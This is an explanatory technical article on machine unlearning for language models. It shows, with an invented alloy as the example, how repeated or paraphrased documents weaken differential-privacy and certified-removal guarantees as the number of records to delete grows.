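# How repeated hazardous content weakens data-deletion guarantees for language models

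## What a deletion guarantee promises, and for how many records

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web. Some of those documents contain material that the developer or somebody else later wants removed from the model: personal data, copyrighted work, or instructions that could help a person do serious harm. Deleting the documents from storage is easy, but removing their effect on the model is hard because training spreads the influence of each document over a huge number of parameters, the numerical settings that determine the model's output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find one example's share of the parameters and erase it like an entry in a database. Research into substitutes for this kind of erasure is called machine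 unlearning. It first developed in response to privacy law, in particular the European Union's "right to be forgotten", and later took on safety aims.

The most rigorous results in the field are mathematical guarantees stated in terms of individual items of training data, but a piece of knowledge rarely appears in just one item. Suppose 1,000 pages in a training corpus say that halvorite, an invented alloy, melts at 1,347 °C, and let this harmless fact stand in for a hazardous one. If someone wants a model that cannot supply the figure, whether a deletion guarantee helps depends on which of the 1,000 pages it covers and how strong it remains when it covers many of them.

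### Records, deletion lists and the retraining baseline

In formal work, the training data is a set D of records. A record, also called the privacy unit, is whatever counts as one item under the guarantee, such as a document. A person who wants something removed supplies a deletion list U, a subset of D usually called the forget set. The retraining baseline is the model the developer would get by training again from scratch on D \ U, the records not on the list.

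The starting parameters and the order of the training data are usually random, so two runs on the same records give different models. The baseline is therefore a probability distribution over models, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose output has the same distribution as retraining on D \ U. Retraining satisfies this definition trivially, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". But training a modern model takes weeks of work and resources worth millions, according to *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021), so most researchers in the field look for cheaper procedures whose results are close to the baseline.

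The baseline, a model trained without the deleted records, can still do well on them. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 40,000 small photographs in ten classes, then trained another without a random 5,000 of them. The second classifier still labelled 86.32% of the deleted photographs correctly, about the same as its 85.91% on separate test photographs. It had learned what a ship looks like, for example, from the remaining photographs of ships. In their scoring, a deletion method does best by matching that 86%, and driving the figure lower also counts as an error. The number does not carry over to text, because "ship" is a far broader thing to learn than one melting point. But in text too, the baseline lacks only what the records listed for deletion could alone have supplied.

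### What ε and δ limit

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a limit on the training procedure itself, in force before anyone asks for a deletion. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

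Suppose an examiner receives a finished model and has to decide whether a certain page was in the training data. Let S be the set of models for which the examiner would answer "yes". That answer can be at most e^ε times as likely when the page was in the data as when it was not. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. So if the examiner wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the models trained without the page, they can correctly answer "yes" for at most about 1.1% of the models trained with it at ε = 0.1, and 7.4% at ε = 2. The other number, δ, is a small allowance added to this limit. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) describe δ as, conceptually, an upper bound on the chance that the ε limit fails.

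Smaller values of both mean a stronger limit. Theorists prefer ε well below 1, though Huang and Canonne (2023) note in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* that deployed systems commonly use much larger values. The usual way to get such a limit is DP-SGD, a training method that caps each record's gradient (its contribution to the parameter update) and adds random noise to obscure any single record's contribution.

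Certified unlearning keeps the inequality and changes what it compares. Guo and colleagues defined it for one deleted record. Sekhari and colleagues extended it to any list U of up to m records. Write Ā for the deletion procedure, which takes a list and a trained model and returns a new model. Leaving out some stored statistics that Ā may also use, the pair of procedures achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if

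Pr[Ā(U, A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(D \ U)) ∈ S] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two sides exchanged. On the left is a model that trained on everything and then went through deletion. On the right is a model that never met the listed records and went through the procedure with nothing to delete. The examiner's job is now to tell "trained on it, then deleted" from "never trained on it". Here ε caps how much likelier any verdict can be in one case than in the other, and δ is again the slack. The original definition of unlearning, Huang and Canonne note, demanded ε = 0. The maximum m is part of the guarantee, and it cannot grow without limit before the model's accuracy suffers.

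A deletion guarantee needs more than new parameters that lie close to the baseline's. Guo and colleagues show why with a small linear model in which each record has its own weight, which is zero unless the record was in the training data. A deletion step that shrinks the weight to nearly zero puts the model very close to the baseline, but anyone who looks at the weight can still see that the record was there. Their method therefore adds enough randomness during training to hide whatever the deletion step leaves behind.

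Thudi, Jia and colleagues raise a related objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*: different datasets can yield the same model, so showing that a model is close to a retrained one does not prove that anyone deleted anything. A certificate therefore has to rest on the deletion procedure and its proof rather than on the final parameters.

If training was differentially private, the developer can meet a request to delete one record without changing the model, because the model depends little on any single record. The same is true for a list of m records only if the privacy limit holds for datasets that differ in m records. A model can also allow deletion without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new case by the closest one, is not differentially private, but Guo and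 colleagues point out that removing a stored example is enough to delete it exactly.

Neither inequality depends on what the records are about. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, stress that the differential privacy limit holds however the records in a dataset are related. But they question how meaningful the limit is for a secret that several records share.

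### What counts as one record

The same ε and δ can give quite different guarantees depending on what counts as a record. Suppose a handbook on the alloy halvorite is 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and gives the melting point near the beginning and again near the end. Its author has also written forty shorter pages about the alloy.

- If a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the handbook takes up about five records, and two of them carry the figure. The guarantee limits the effect of each one taken singly.
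- If a record is a document, the guarantee limits the effect of the whole handbook, both statements included.
- If a record is everything by one author, it limits the handbook and the forty pages together.

The last promise is much the strongest, and an (ε, δ) pair quoted without its unit gives no hint of which one applies.

Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, uses the first of these units. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training pipeline packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, and two repeated sequences count as separate records. This repetition comes from the training recipe and is separate from any duplication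 in the web data itself.

The number of records also varies from person to person. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted records per sender in a collection of emails from the company Enron. The median sender had 2 and the average was 13.2, but one sender had 5,049. If each email counts as one record, that sender gets far weaker protection than someone who wrote a single email, although the same ε applies to both. Counting all of a sender's emails as one record gives every sender the same guarantee.

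Even if a record includes everything one person wrote, it may not include every copy of the information. Brown and colleagues give the example of Alice, who messages Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob then messages Charlie about it. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave the news of her divorce in Bob's messages.

### Four ways the same content recurs

Bob's message to Charlie is one kind of repetition, and a web corpus has others. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 halvorite pages are exact duplicates, where other sites have reposted a supplier's data sheet, or a long passage of it, word for word. Another 250 are near-duplicates, with a new date or a few altered words. A hundred are paraphrases, which restate the sheet's content in different words ("the alloy turns liquid at 1,347 °C"). The last 50 are same-fact documents, whose authors never saw the sheet. One reports a laboratory's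 own measurement. Another is a forum post in which a user complains that a furnace with a maximum temperature of 1,340 °C is seven degrees too cool to melt halvorite, which implies the melting point without stating it.

All four have counterparts in real data. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for cleaning web-scale training text, traces some near-duplicates to crawlers that fetch the same page on different dates, after small updates or formatting changes. It also reports documents with equivalent meaning whose wording differs so much that text-matching filters miss them. For same-fact documents, Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked records of shell companies that about 300 journalists discussed in private for a year before publishing. A model trained on the journalists' emails could have learned the subject of the investigation even if no two emails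 were close to being copies.

These categories sort texts by wording, which may matter less to a model than to a filter. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models grow more capable, documents with the same meaning come to produce the same gradients, so a paraphrase acts in training much as a second copy would. If this holds widely, the number of records that act as copies of the halvorite sheet depends partly on the model and can rise even if the corpus doesn't change.

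### Two separate failures

Suppose first that somebody finds and lists all 1,000 pages. The retraining baseline is then trained without any page that states the melting point, so it is the right comparison. (It might still infer the melting point from data on similar alloys. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing data gives no guarantee about outputs, because models generalise.) But a bound that is tight for one page loosens as the group grows, and for 1,000 pages it can be so loose that a model that recites the melting point on request would still satisfy it. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem, because its ε is zero for a list of any length, but it requires paying for another training run.

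Now suppose the list holds one page. The bound can be very strong, and the developer could even retrain and get ε = 0. But the baseline has trained on the other 999 pages and gives 1,347 °C when asked, so a successful deletion procedure produces a model that does the same. The certificate is true even though the model still has the knowledge. Lowering ε does not help, because it only brings the model closer to that baseline.

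Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single training sequence, but can generally provide it if many sequences contain relevant information. The per-sequence guarantee holds in both cases.

The second failure can also happen by accident, even in data built to test deletion. *LoTUS* (2025) reports that MUFAC, a public image dataset for unlearning, contained identical pictures under different filenames, and that some of these pictures were on both the deletion list and the list of data to keep. Until someone cleaned the dataset, a method could perfectly remove a listed picture and still leave an identical copy in the training data.

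Real requests will often list more than one page but not all of them. A person who searches for the exact text of the halvorite data sheet will find and list the 600 duplicates. The bound then has to cover 600 records, which weakens it, and 400 other pages still give the melting point. Adding those pages to the list would cover them too, but would weaken the bound further.

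## How the bound weakens as the group grows

The bound weakens as the deletion list grows, by an amount that follows from the definition of differential privacy alone. A limit for one record implies a looser limit for any k records together. Privacy researchers call this group privacy.

### Removing one page at a time

Start with the full training data, D₀, and remove k pages one after another. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ in which neighbours differ by a single page and the last dataset has none of the k pages. Nobody has to train on the datasets in the middle, which serve only the argument. For any set S of models, let p₀ be the probability that training on D₀ produces a model in S, p₁ the same probability for D₁, and so on. The per-record limit applies to each pair of neighbours:

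p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ

p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ

Substituting the second line into the first gives

p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + δ(1 + e^ε),

and carrying on to the end of the chain gives

p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The terms in the last bracket form a geometric series that sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). So if a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one record, then for k records ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) state the rule in this form in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. The new δ grows faster than k because each link's allowance is multiplied by the factors of all the links before it.

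Many papers use a simpler expression for the second part, k·e^(kε)·δ, which replaces every term of the series with the larger value e^(kε). *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes this expression from a tutorial by Salil Vadhan. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one page, the two versions compare as follows.

| Pages, k | Group ε | Factor e^(kε) | δ from the series | δ from the simpler form |
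|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000011 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.000016 | 0.000027 |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 | 0.21 | 2.2 |

Once the group's δ passes 1, the bound is vacuous, because no probability is larger than 1 and the inequality therefore holds for any training procedure. The simpler form is vacuous by 100 pages, and the series becomes vacuous at 116. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, give the rule of thumb that group privacy becomes vacuous for groups of about ln(1/δ)/ε records, which is 138 here.

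The guarantee weakens faster than the ε column suggests. The group's bound, kε, grows linearly with k, but the most that inspecting the model can multiply an observer's odds by is e^(kε), which grows exponentially. Leaving δ aside, an observer who starts out thinking it equally likely that the pages were in the training data or not can become at most 52% sure that they were there if k is 1, 73% if k is 10, and 99.995% if k is 100. With a larger per-record ε, the guarantee becomes very weak at a much smaller k. At ε = 2, VaultGemma's value for each sequence, the factor for ten sequences is already about 485 million.

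The same arithmetic applies to a model's answers. Let S be the set of models that answer "1,347 °C" when asked for halvorite's melting point, and suppose that 1 in 10,000 models trained without the pages would give this answer by chance. If one page gives the figure, at most 1.1 in 10,000 models trained with it can answer correctly. If ten pages do, the limit is 2.9 in 10,000. At 92 pages the right-hand side passes 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out a training procedure that almost always produces a model that answers correctly.

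A lemma in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) rearranges the inequality to pₖ ≥ e^(−kε) · p₀ − kδ. Suppose 90% of the models trained on ten halvorite pages could give the melting point. Then at least 33% of the models trained without those pages would have to give it too. That is absurd for an obscure alloy, so models cannot reliably learn the figure from ten pages at this ε. For 100 pages, the argument fails because the right-hand side is below zero.

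### From training to deletion, and backwards from a target

If a developer trained a model with differential privacy and responds to a deletion request by leaving it unchanged, D₀ is the model's training data and Dₖ is the data for the retraining baseline. The group bound is then the guarantee that the deletion certificate provides. The certificate also requires the reverse inequality, which follows from applying the same chain from Dₖ to D₀.

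The guarantee weakens in the same way when requests arrive one after another. Huang and Canonne consider deletion procedures that store no extra statistics and leave the model unchanged when the deletion list is empty. They prove that if such a procedure meets (ε, δ) for one request, it meets kε and δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) after k separate requests. Someone who finds the 600 reposts of the halvorite data sheet one by one and sends a request for each therefore has a proven guarantee of only 600ε. If the certificate covers lists of 600, sending all 600 in one request keeps the guarantee at ε.

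A developer can also choose the guarantee for the group first and calculate the per-record values from it. For a group of 1,000 pages to have ε = 1, the per-record ε must be 0.001, at which one page can change the probability of any outcome by about 0.1%. With these values the series adds up to about 1,717, so a group δ of 10⁻⁶ requires a per-record δ of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such a model could learn almost nothing from any single page, including the harmless ones, because the guarantee applies equally to every record in the corpus.

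### Where linear growth stops

In the table above, δ rises along with ε. Developers more often fix δ at a very small value and calculate ε for that value. In that case, ε grows faster than k.

The reason is easiest to see through the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of getting a particular model with a record in the data and the probability without it. Ordinary ε-differential privacy puts a ceiling on this quantity. Bun and Steinke's alternative, zero-concentrated differential privacy, limits its whole distribution with a single number, ρ. Formally, a training procedure A satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every α > 1,

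D_α(A(D) ‖ A(D′)) ≤ ρα,

where D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are that gives more weight to rare, very large ratios as α increases. Roughly, the privacy loss then behaves like a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

Adding Gaussian noise is the standard way to get such a limit. If one record can shift a quantity by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, then ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A group of k records can shift the quantity by up to kΔ, which multiplies ρ by k². Bun and Steinke prove that the bound k²ρ holds for groups of k records under any procedure that satisfies ρ-zCDP. They again use a chain of datasets and apply a kind of triangle inequality for Rényi divergence at each link. The factor k² can't be reduced, because Gaussian noise reaches k²ρ exactly.

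To translate back into ε and δ, they show that ρ-zCDP implies (ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), δ)-differential privacy for every δ above zero. For a group of k this becomes

ε = k²ρ + 2k√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The term k²ρ is the mean of the privacy loss, and the other term is an allowance for its spread, which grows only in proportion to k. With ρ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 0.24 for one record, 2.5 for 10 and 33.5 for 100. The first tenfold increase in group size raises ε roughly tenfold, and the next raises it nearly fourteenfold. The two terms are equal at about 235 records, and k²ρ is the larger beyond that. For 1,000 records, ε is about 1,235, of which k²ρ contributes 1,000.

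At 100 records, the zCDP bound gives an ε of 33.5 with δ still at one in a million, so it remains meaningful, at least formally. The generic chain gives a lower ε of 23.6, which is 100 times the single-record value, but its δ is about 67,000. A bound guarantees nothing once δ reaches 1, and the chain's δ has already passed 1 at 53 records.

### Counting copies inside DP-SGD

The chain argument uses only a training procedure's ε and δ, so it applies to any procedure but is usually loose for a particular one. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), this is partly because different pairs of datasets can determine different parts of a per-record guarantee. One pair may be the worst case for an observer who tolerates few false alarms, and another for an observer who tolerates many. A conversion that uses only the guarantee may combine these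 worst cases, even though no single pair of datasets produces them all.

Ganesh instead analyses the individual training rounds of a version of DP-SGD in which each round includes every record independently with probability q and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the capped gradients. The number of records from a group of k that take part in a round therefore follows the binomial distribution Binom(k, q). If each of them contributes a gradient of the maximum length, all in the same direction, the group shifts the sum by that number times the maximum length. With nine records and q = 1/100, none of the nine takes part in about 91% of rounds, one does in about 8%, and two or more do in about 0.3%.

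An observer of one round thus has to tell plain Gaussian noise from Gaussian noise whose centre has shifted by a random amount drawn from Binom(k, q). *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) had shown how to compute the privacy loss for noise with a random centre of this kind, which it calls a mixture of Gaussians. Ganesh applies this method to a single round, combines the result across all rounds of training, and computes ε for the whole group directly at the chosen δ, without converting it from a single-record guarantee.

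He tests this on a common benchmark with 2,000 rounds at a sampling rate of 1/100, which corresponds to 20 passes over 50,000 small images, and δ = 10⁻⁶. He compares his ε with the one from the chain and with a lower bound, the straight line given by k times the single-record ε. His curve stays close to the straight line even where ε is around 50, while the chain's ε grows exponentially over the same range. He calls the near-linear growth perhaps surprising. It is compatible with the k² rule, whose linear term is also the larger one until the group gets big.

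The chain can also cause numerical problems, because software that uses it to certify a group at δ = 10⁻⁶ has to find a per-record guarantee at a far smaller δ. For nine records and a group ε of 40, for example, the simpler form requires a per-record δ of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the cap, the standard tool at the time, part of Google's TensorFlow Privacy library, returned an infinite ε for every group of nine or more records. The new method gave a finite value close to the straight line, so an infinite ε from such a tool may be only a rounding problem.

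Many training runs use batches of a fixed size instead of including each record independently. Each record from the group then replaces another record whose gradient may point the opposite way, so one record can shift the gradient sum by twice the cap. When Ganesh doubled the noise to compensate, the results were nearly the same as before.

Ganesh's bound is tight, meaning that DP-SGD reaches it exactly in some case, though a special one. All k records have the same gradient, at the maximum length, in every round, and all other records have a gradient of zero. The observer also sees the model after every round, whereas users of a released model normally see only the last version. Ganesh conjectures that hiding the intermediate versions would improve the bound little or not at all for the kind of loss function neural networks have. The known improvements all require further assumptions, such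 as convexity, that these networks don't meet.

*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise and to groups in which some members add their records and others withdraw theirs. It also shows that with noise five times the cap, a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 and a target of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for groups of 16, the chain allows fewer than 100 rounds of training, while the paper's tighter analysis allows more than 1,000. The two give nearly the same bound for a single round with heavy noise and rare sampling, but small gaps add up quickly over many rounds.

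Better accounting like this can make a guarantee for 16 records usable, but not one for 1,000 copies at an ordinary per-record ε. Even if ε grew only linearly with the number of copies, a per-record ε of 0.1 would become 100, which is far too high.

### Why identical copies are the worst case

A hundred copies of the halvorite data sheet have the same group ε as a hundred unrelated pages, but the copies can change a model much more because their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

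Consider one training step that uses all the data. With Gaussian noise, the exact trade-off between ε and δ depends only on how far the records can shift the sum of gradients, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, as Balle and colleagues explain. Suppose that each of the k records has a gradient of length 1, the cap, and that every two of these gradients have the same cosine c. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared length of the sum is then k (each gradient with itself) plus k(k − 1)c (each gradient with every other), so the length is

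√(k + k(k − 1)c).

The table gives this length for 100 records, along with the ε from the zCDP formula at ρ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Cosine between gradients, c | Length of the sum | ε for these 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical copies) | 100 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 21.8 |
| 0.1 | 33 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

The middle column shows the effective group size, which is the number of exact copies, each with a gradient at the cap, that would move the model as far in this step as the records do together. A hundred pages with gradients at right angles have an effective group size of 10. A hundred exact duplicates always have an effective group size of 100, because the same text gives the same gradient when the model is the same. No other set of 100 records can exceed that, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together.

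Even a weak resemblance matters when the group is large. For large k, the length is close to k√c, so it grows in proportion to k, as it does for copies. A thousand records have an effective group size of about 32 if they are at right angles to one another, 105 if the cosine between them is 0.01, and 318 if it is 0.1. So the 50 same-fact documents about halvorite can reinforce each other in training even if they don't look much like the data sheet or one another. How much real near-duplicates and paraphrases add has to be measured. It also depends on the model, if *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* is right that more capable models produce the same gradients for documents with the same meaning.

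Bun and Steinke find a similar contrast by measuring information. If the n records in a dataset are independent of one another, the output of a ρ-zCDP procedure can carry at most ρn nats of information about them (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If all the records are copies of one random value, the limit is ρn² nats. At ρ = 0.001, these limits are 0.14 bits for a hundred independent records and 14.4 bits for a hundred copies. A random four-digit number carries 13.3 bits, so with 96 or more copies the limit no longer rules out a model that contains the entire melting point.

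A real procedure can also come close to the quadratic limit. In one of Bun and Steinke's examples, every record is the same random string of d bits, and the procedure publishes the average of the records with Gaussian noise added. Once the number of copies is well above √(d/ρ), anyone can recover most of the string from the published average.

In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) study how large an observer's advantage can get under pure differential privacy (δ = 0) when a record occurs k times. The advantage is the rate of correct "yes" answers minus the rate of false ones. Treating the group as if it had an ε of kε gives a ceiling of tanh(kε/2). Che, Xu and Yuan prove that the true maximum is lower for every k ≥ 2, and that for even k it is 1 − e^(−kε/2). A procedure that publishes a noisy count of the copies reaches this maximum, so noisy counting is the worst case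 for privacy. At ε = 0.1, the correction lowers the ceiling from 0.46 to 0.39 for 10 copies but makes almost no difference for 100, where the exact maximum is already 0.993.

A formal guarantee has to count every document on a hazardous topic, even if the effective group size is smaller. If 100 documents act like 33 copies, setting the noise for a group of 33 is not enough, because differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including one in which the 100 documents are identical. The cosine can also change from one training step to the next. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025), which studies guarantees for particular secrets instead of particular records, gives a counterexample to a similar shortcut. For any group size k, it constructs a procedure that meets the guarantee for groups of that size and still leaks heavily about a secret that affects more than k records.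 The effective group size is still useful for estimating what a set of documents does to a model.

### A vacuous bound does not prove a leak

All the bounds in this section are upper limits. When one passes 1, or allows an observer 99.995% certainty, the proof no longer rules out a leak, but the model may still contain no information about the records. In real training, a group's effect can stay below the limit because the gradients of different documents are rarely parallel and many are shorter than the cap. A page's gradient also tends to shrink as the model learns to predict the page, whereas in Ganesh's worst case it stays at full length until training ends.

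Che and colleagues tested how far the bound can be from measured memorisation. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open language model with 410 million parameters, on data containing test strings repeated up to eight times. They measured memorisation on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the model's score on a string when it was in the training data with its score when it was not. With differentially private training at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, memorisation did not exceed 0.006 in any of 28 settings, and nobody could extract a string. Most of these settings are weak tests of the bound's accuracy, because a result near zero cannot test a high bound, and the bound was already 0.46 for a single copy at ε = 1. The results showed no violations in the eight settings where the bound was low enough to detect one.

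So a model can have a nearly useless guarantee for eight copies and still show no measurable memorisation of them. Without the noise, memorisation scores in the same experiment rose nearly eightyfold, from 0.007 for one copy to 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. The experiment tested only fine-tuning with at most eight copies, which leaves open what happens with hundreds of copies in a full training run.

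## How many records a removal certificate can cover

The group bound applies when a developer trains with differential privacy and then leaves the model unchanged when deletion requests arrive. A developer can also correct the model after each request or retrain part of it. The resulting certificates depend on m, the number of listed records, in quite different ways.

### Correcting the model with a Newton step

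Guo and colleagues designed their procedure for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training looks for the weights w* that minimise a total loss. Each record contributes one term to this loss, including a small penalty on large weights. The loss is convex, so its graph is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deleting a record removes its term, which moves the lowest point.

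The procedure estimates the new position from two quantities. One is the gradient Δ of the deleted term at w*. The other is the Hessian H of the remaining loss, a matrix that describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The new weights are

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

which is one step of Newton's method. If the loss is quadratic, as in least-squares regression, the step lands exactly on the new lowest point and the certificate has ε = 0. With other losses, such as the one in logistic regression, the curvature changes along the way and the step misses by a little. The gradient at the true lowest point would be zero, so the gradient that remains at w⁻, known as the residual, measures the miss. It can also give away something about the deleted record.

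Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term, b·w, to the training loss, where b is a vector of Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation σ. Someone who inspects the weights w then can't reliably tell a small residual from a slightly different b. The certificate holds as long as the length of the residual is at most σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). The developer can add up the bounds for successive deletions and retrain from scratch once the total exceeds this limit.

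If the developer removes m records in a single step, the residual is at most

4γm²C²/(λ²(n − m)).

Here n is the number of training records, C limits the gradient of one record's loss, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. When m is small compared with n, the bound grows roughly as m², so ten times as many deletions raise it about a hundredfold, and σ has to rise by the same factor to keep ε unchanged. One factor of m comes from the length of the step, since m records can push the weights m times as far as one can. The other comes from the curvature, which can change m times as much over that distance.

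Identical copies come closest to this limit because the residual grows roughly with the square of the effective group size. If the records had orthogonal gradients, the residual would grow only in proportion to m.

Removing records one at a time gives a much tighter bound on the residual than removing them in a single batch. After each deletion, the current weights exactly minimize the remaining loss plus a small linear term. The linear term doesn't change the curvature, so the bound on the residual added by the next Newton step is no larger than it was for the first, and the total after m deletions is at most about m times the bound for one. For the 600 word-for-word reposts of the halvorite data sheet, the bound is about 360,000 times the single-record bound if they are deleted in one batch, but about 600 times if they are deleted separately. Under differential privacy with an unchanged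 model, deleting the same pages through separate requests instead gives a weaker guarantee than deleting them together.

The better bound requires a new Hessian for every deletion. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, avoid this work by computing the Hessian once on the full data and reusing it. Their bound on the distance to the retrained model then grows with m²/n² even if the requests arrive one at a time. They also found that, for all the approximate methods of the time, the certificate fails if a developer used the deleted records to choose a setting such as λ, for example by cross-validation. The choice still depends on those records after their deletion.

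The formula is pessimistic in practice. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Guo and colleagues calculated a bound from the actual data that was several orders of magnitude lower, and the true residual was lower still. On a dataset of a million scene photographs, their classifier could support more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 before it needed retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for a classifier that supported none.

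That classifier was only the last layer of a larger system, and it worked on features from a network trained on public images, which no removal request affected. In a language model, the halvorite pages are in the main network's training data, so a certificate for the last layer would leave their effect on that network in place. Guo and colleagues allow a main network trained on private data if its training was differentially private. The network's ε and the last layer's ε then add up, and group privacy applies to the network's share. To support ten removals in such a system, they trained the network at a tenth of the ε they were aiming for.

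Applying the Newton step to an entire language model isn't realistic. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and would take about four exabytes to store at four bytes each. Guo and colleagues also say their method doesn't support non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks.

### Deletion capacity under differential privacy

A developer can always cover a longer list by adding more noise, so a comparison between procedures has to take accuracy into account. Sekhari and colleagues introduced deletion capacity for this purpose. Let F(w) be the expected loss of a model w on a new record, and F* the lowest expected loss that any model of this kind can reach. For given ε and δ, the deletion capacity is the largest m that satisfies

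E[max F(model after deleting U)] − F* ≤ α,

where the maximum is over all lists U of up to m records and α is the excess loss the developer is willing to accept. Accuracy therefore has to survive the most damaging list of that length.

Huang and Canonne calculated this capacity for differentially private training with a convex loss. They start from a known training algorithm that satisfies (r²/2)-zCDP for one record, where a smaller r means more noise. With d parameters and n records, its excess loss is of the order of

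1/√n + √d/(rn).

Group privacy enters at the next step. For m records the guarantee becomes (m²r²/2)-zCDP, which translates into an ε of the order of m·r·√log(1/δ). To keep this at the target ε, the developer has to set r to ε/(m√log(1/δ)), so r shrinks in proportion to the length of the list. The second term of the excess loss becomes m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn). Setting that equal to α and solving for m gives

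m = O(nεα/√(d log(1/δ))).

The formula is tight, as an argument using copied records shows. Suppose a training procedure protects groups of m records and is accurate on n records. Take a dataset of only n/m records, repeat each one m times, and run the procedure on the result. Changing one original record changes m copies, which the group guarantee covers, so the whole process is an ordinary per-record private procedure for n/m records. It is just as accurate, because repeating every record equally often leaves the average unchanged. Earlier work established how inaccurate any private average of n/m records must be, and that limit gives the same formula. Huang and Canonne state the result for every deletion procedure that works only from the model and the list, although this part of the proof is about differentially private procedures.

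A model with 10⁹ parameters might be trained on 1.3 × 10¹⁰ sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 13 trillion tokens. With ε = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the numerator is 1.3 billion and the denominator is about 152,000, so m is about 8,600. A model with a hundred times as many parameters would have a tenth of that capacity. The capacity also depends heavily on the small allowance δ. For δ = 0, Huang and Canonne prove an upper limit of the order of nεα/d, which is 1.3 records for the 10⁹-parameter model.

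A capacity of 8,600 would cover all 1,000 halvorite pages, but the figure doesn't apply to a real language model. The formula leaves out constants that depend on how steep the loss can be and how far the parameters can range. α is measured relative to those same quantities, so a value of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any familiar measure of a language model's quality. The definition also assumes that the records are drawn independently from one source, but reposts of a data sheet aren't independent.

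The lack of convexity is a bigger obstacle. The estimate of the excess loss assumes that the loss has one lowest point, so that noisy training still ends up near it. A neural network's loss has many local minima, and noise can affect which one training ends up near, so the estimate no longer holds. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee does not need convexity, so a developer could add enough noise to certify a list of 8,600 records for a language model, but would have no theorem guaranteeing that the model still performed well.

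### What the developer has to keep

A removal procedure can cover more records if it stores information in addition to the model. Sekhari and colleagues showed that for convex losses, the capacity can rise from the order of n/√d to n/d^(1/4). Their method uses a correction similar to a Newton step, which needs stored information about the loss's curvature. For a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards by at least a set amount everywhere) and α = 0.01, the differential privacy formula again gives about 8,600 records for the model above, while theirs gives about 33 million. Both figures omit constant factors, and the Hessian of a one-billion-parameter model remains impractical to compute. They also proved that for some losses, no procedure can cover more than a fixed fraction of n at ε = 1, even if it keeps all the remaining data.

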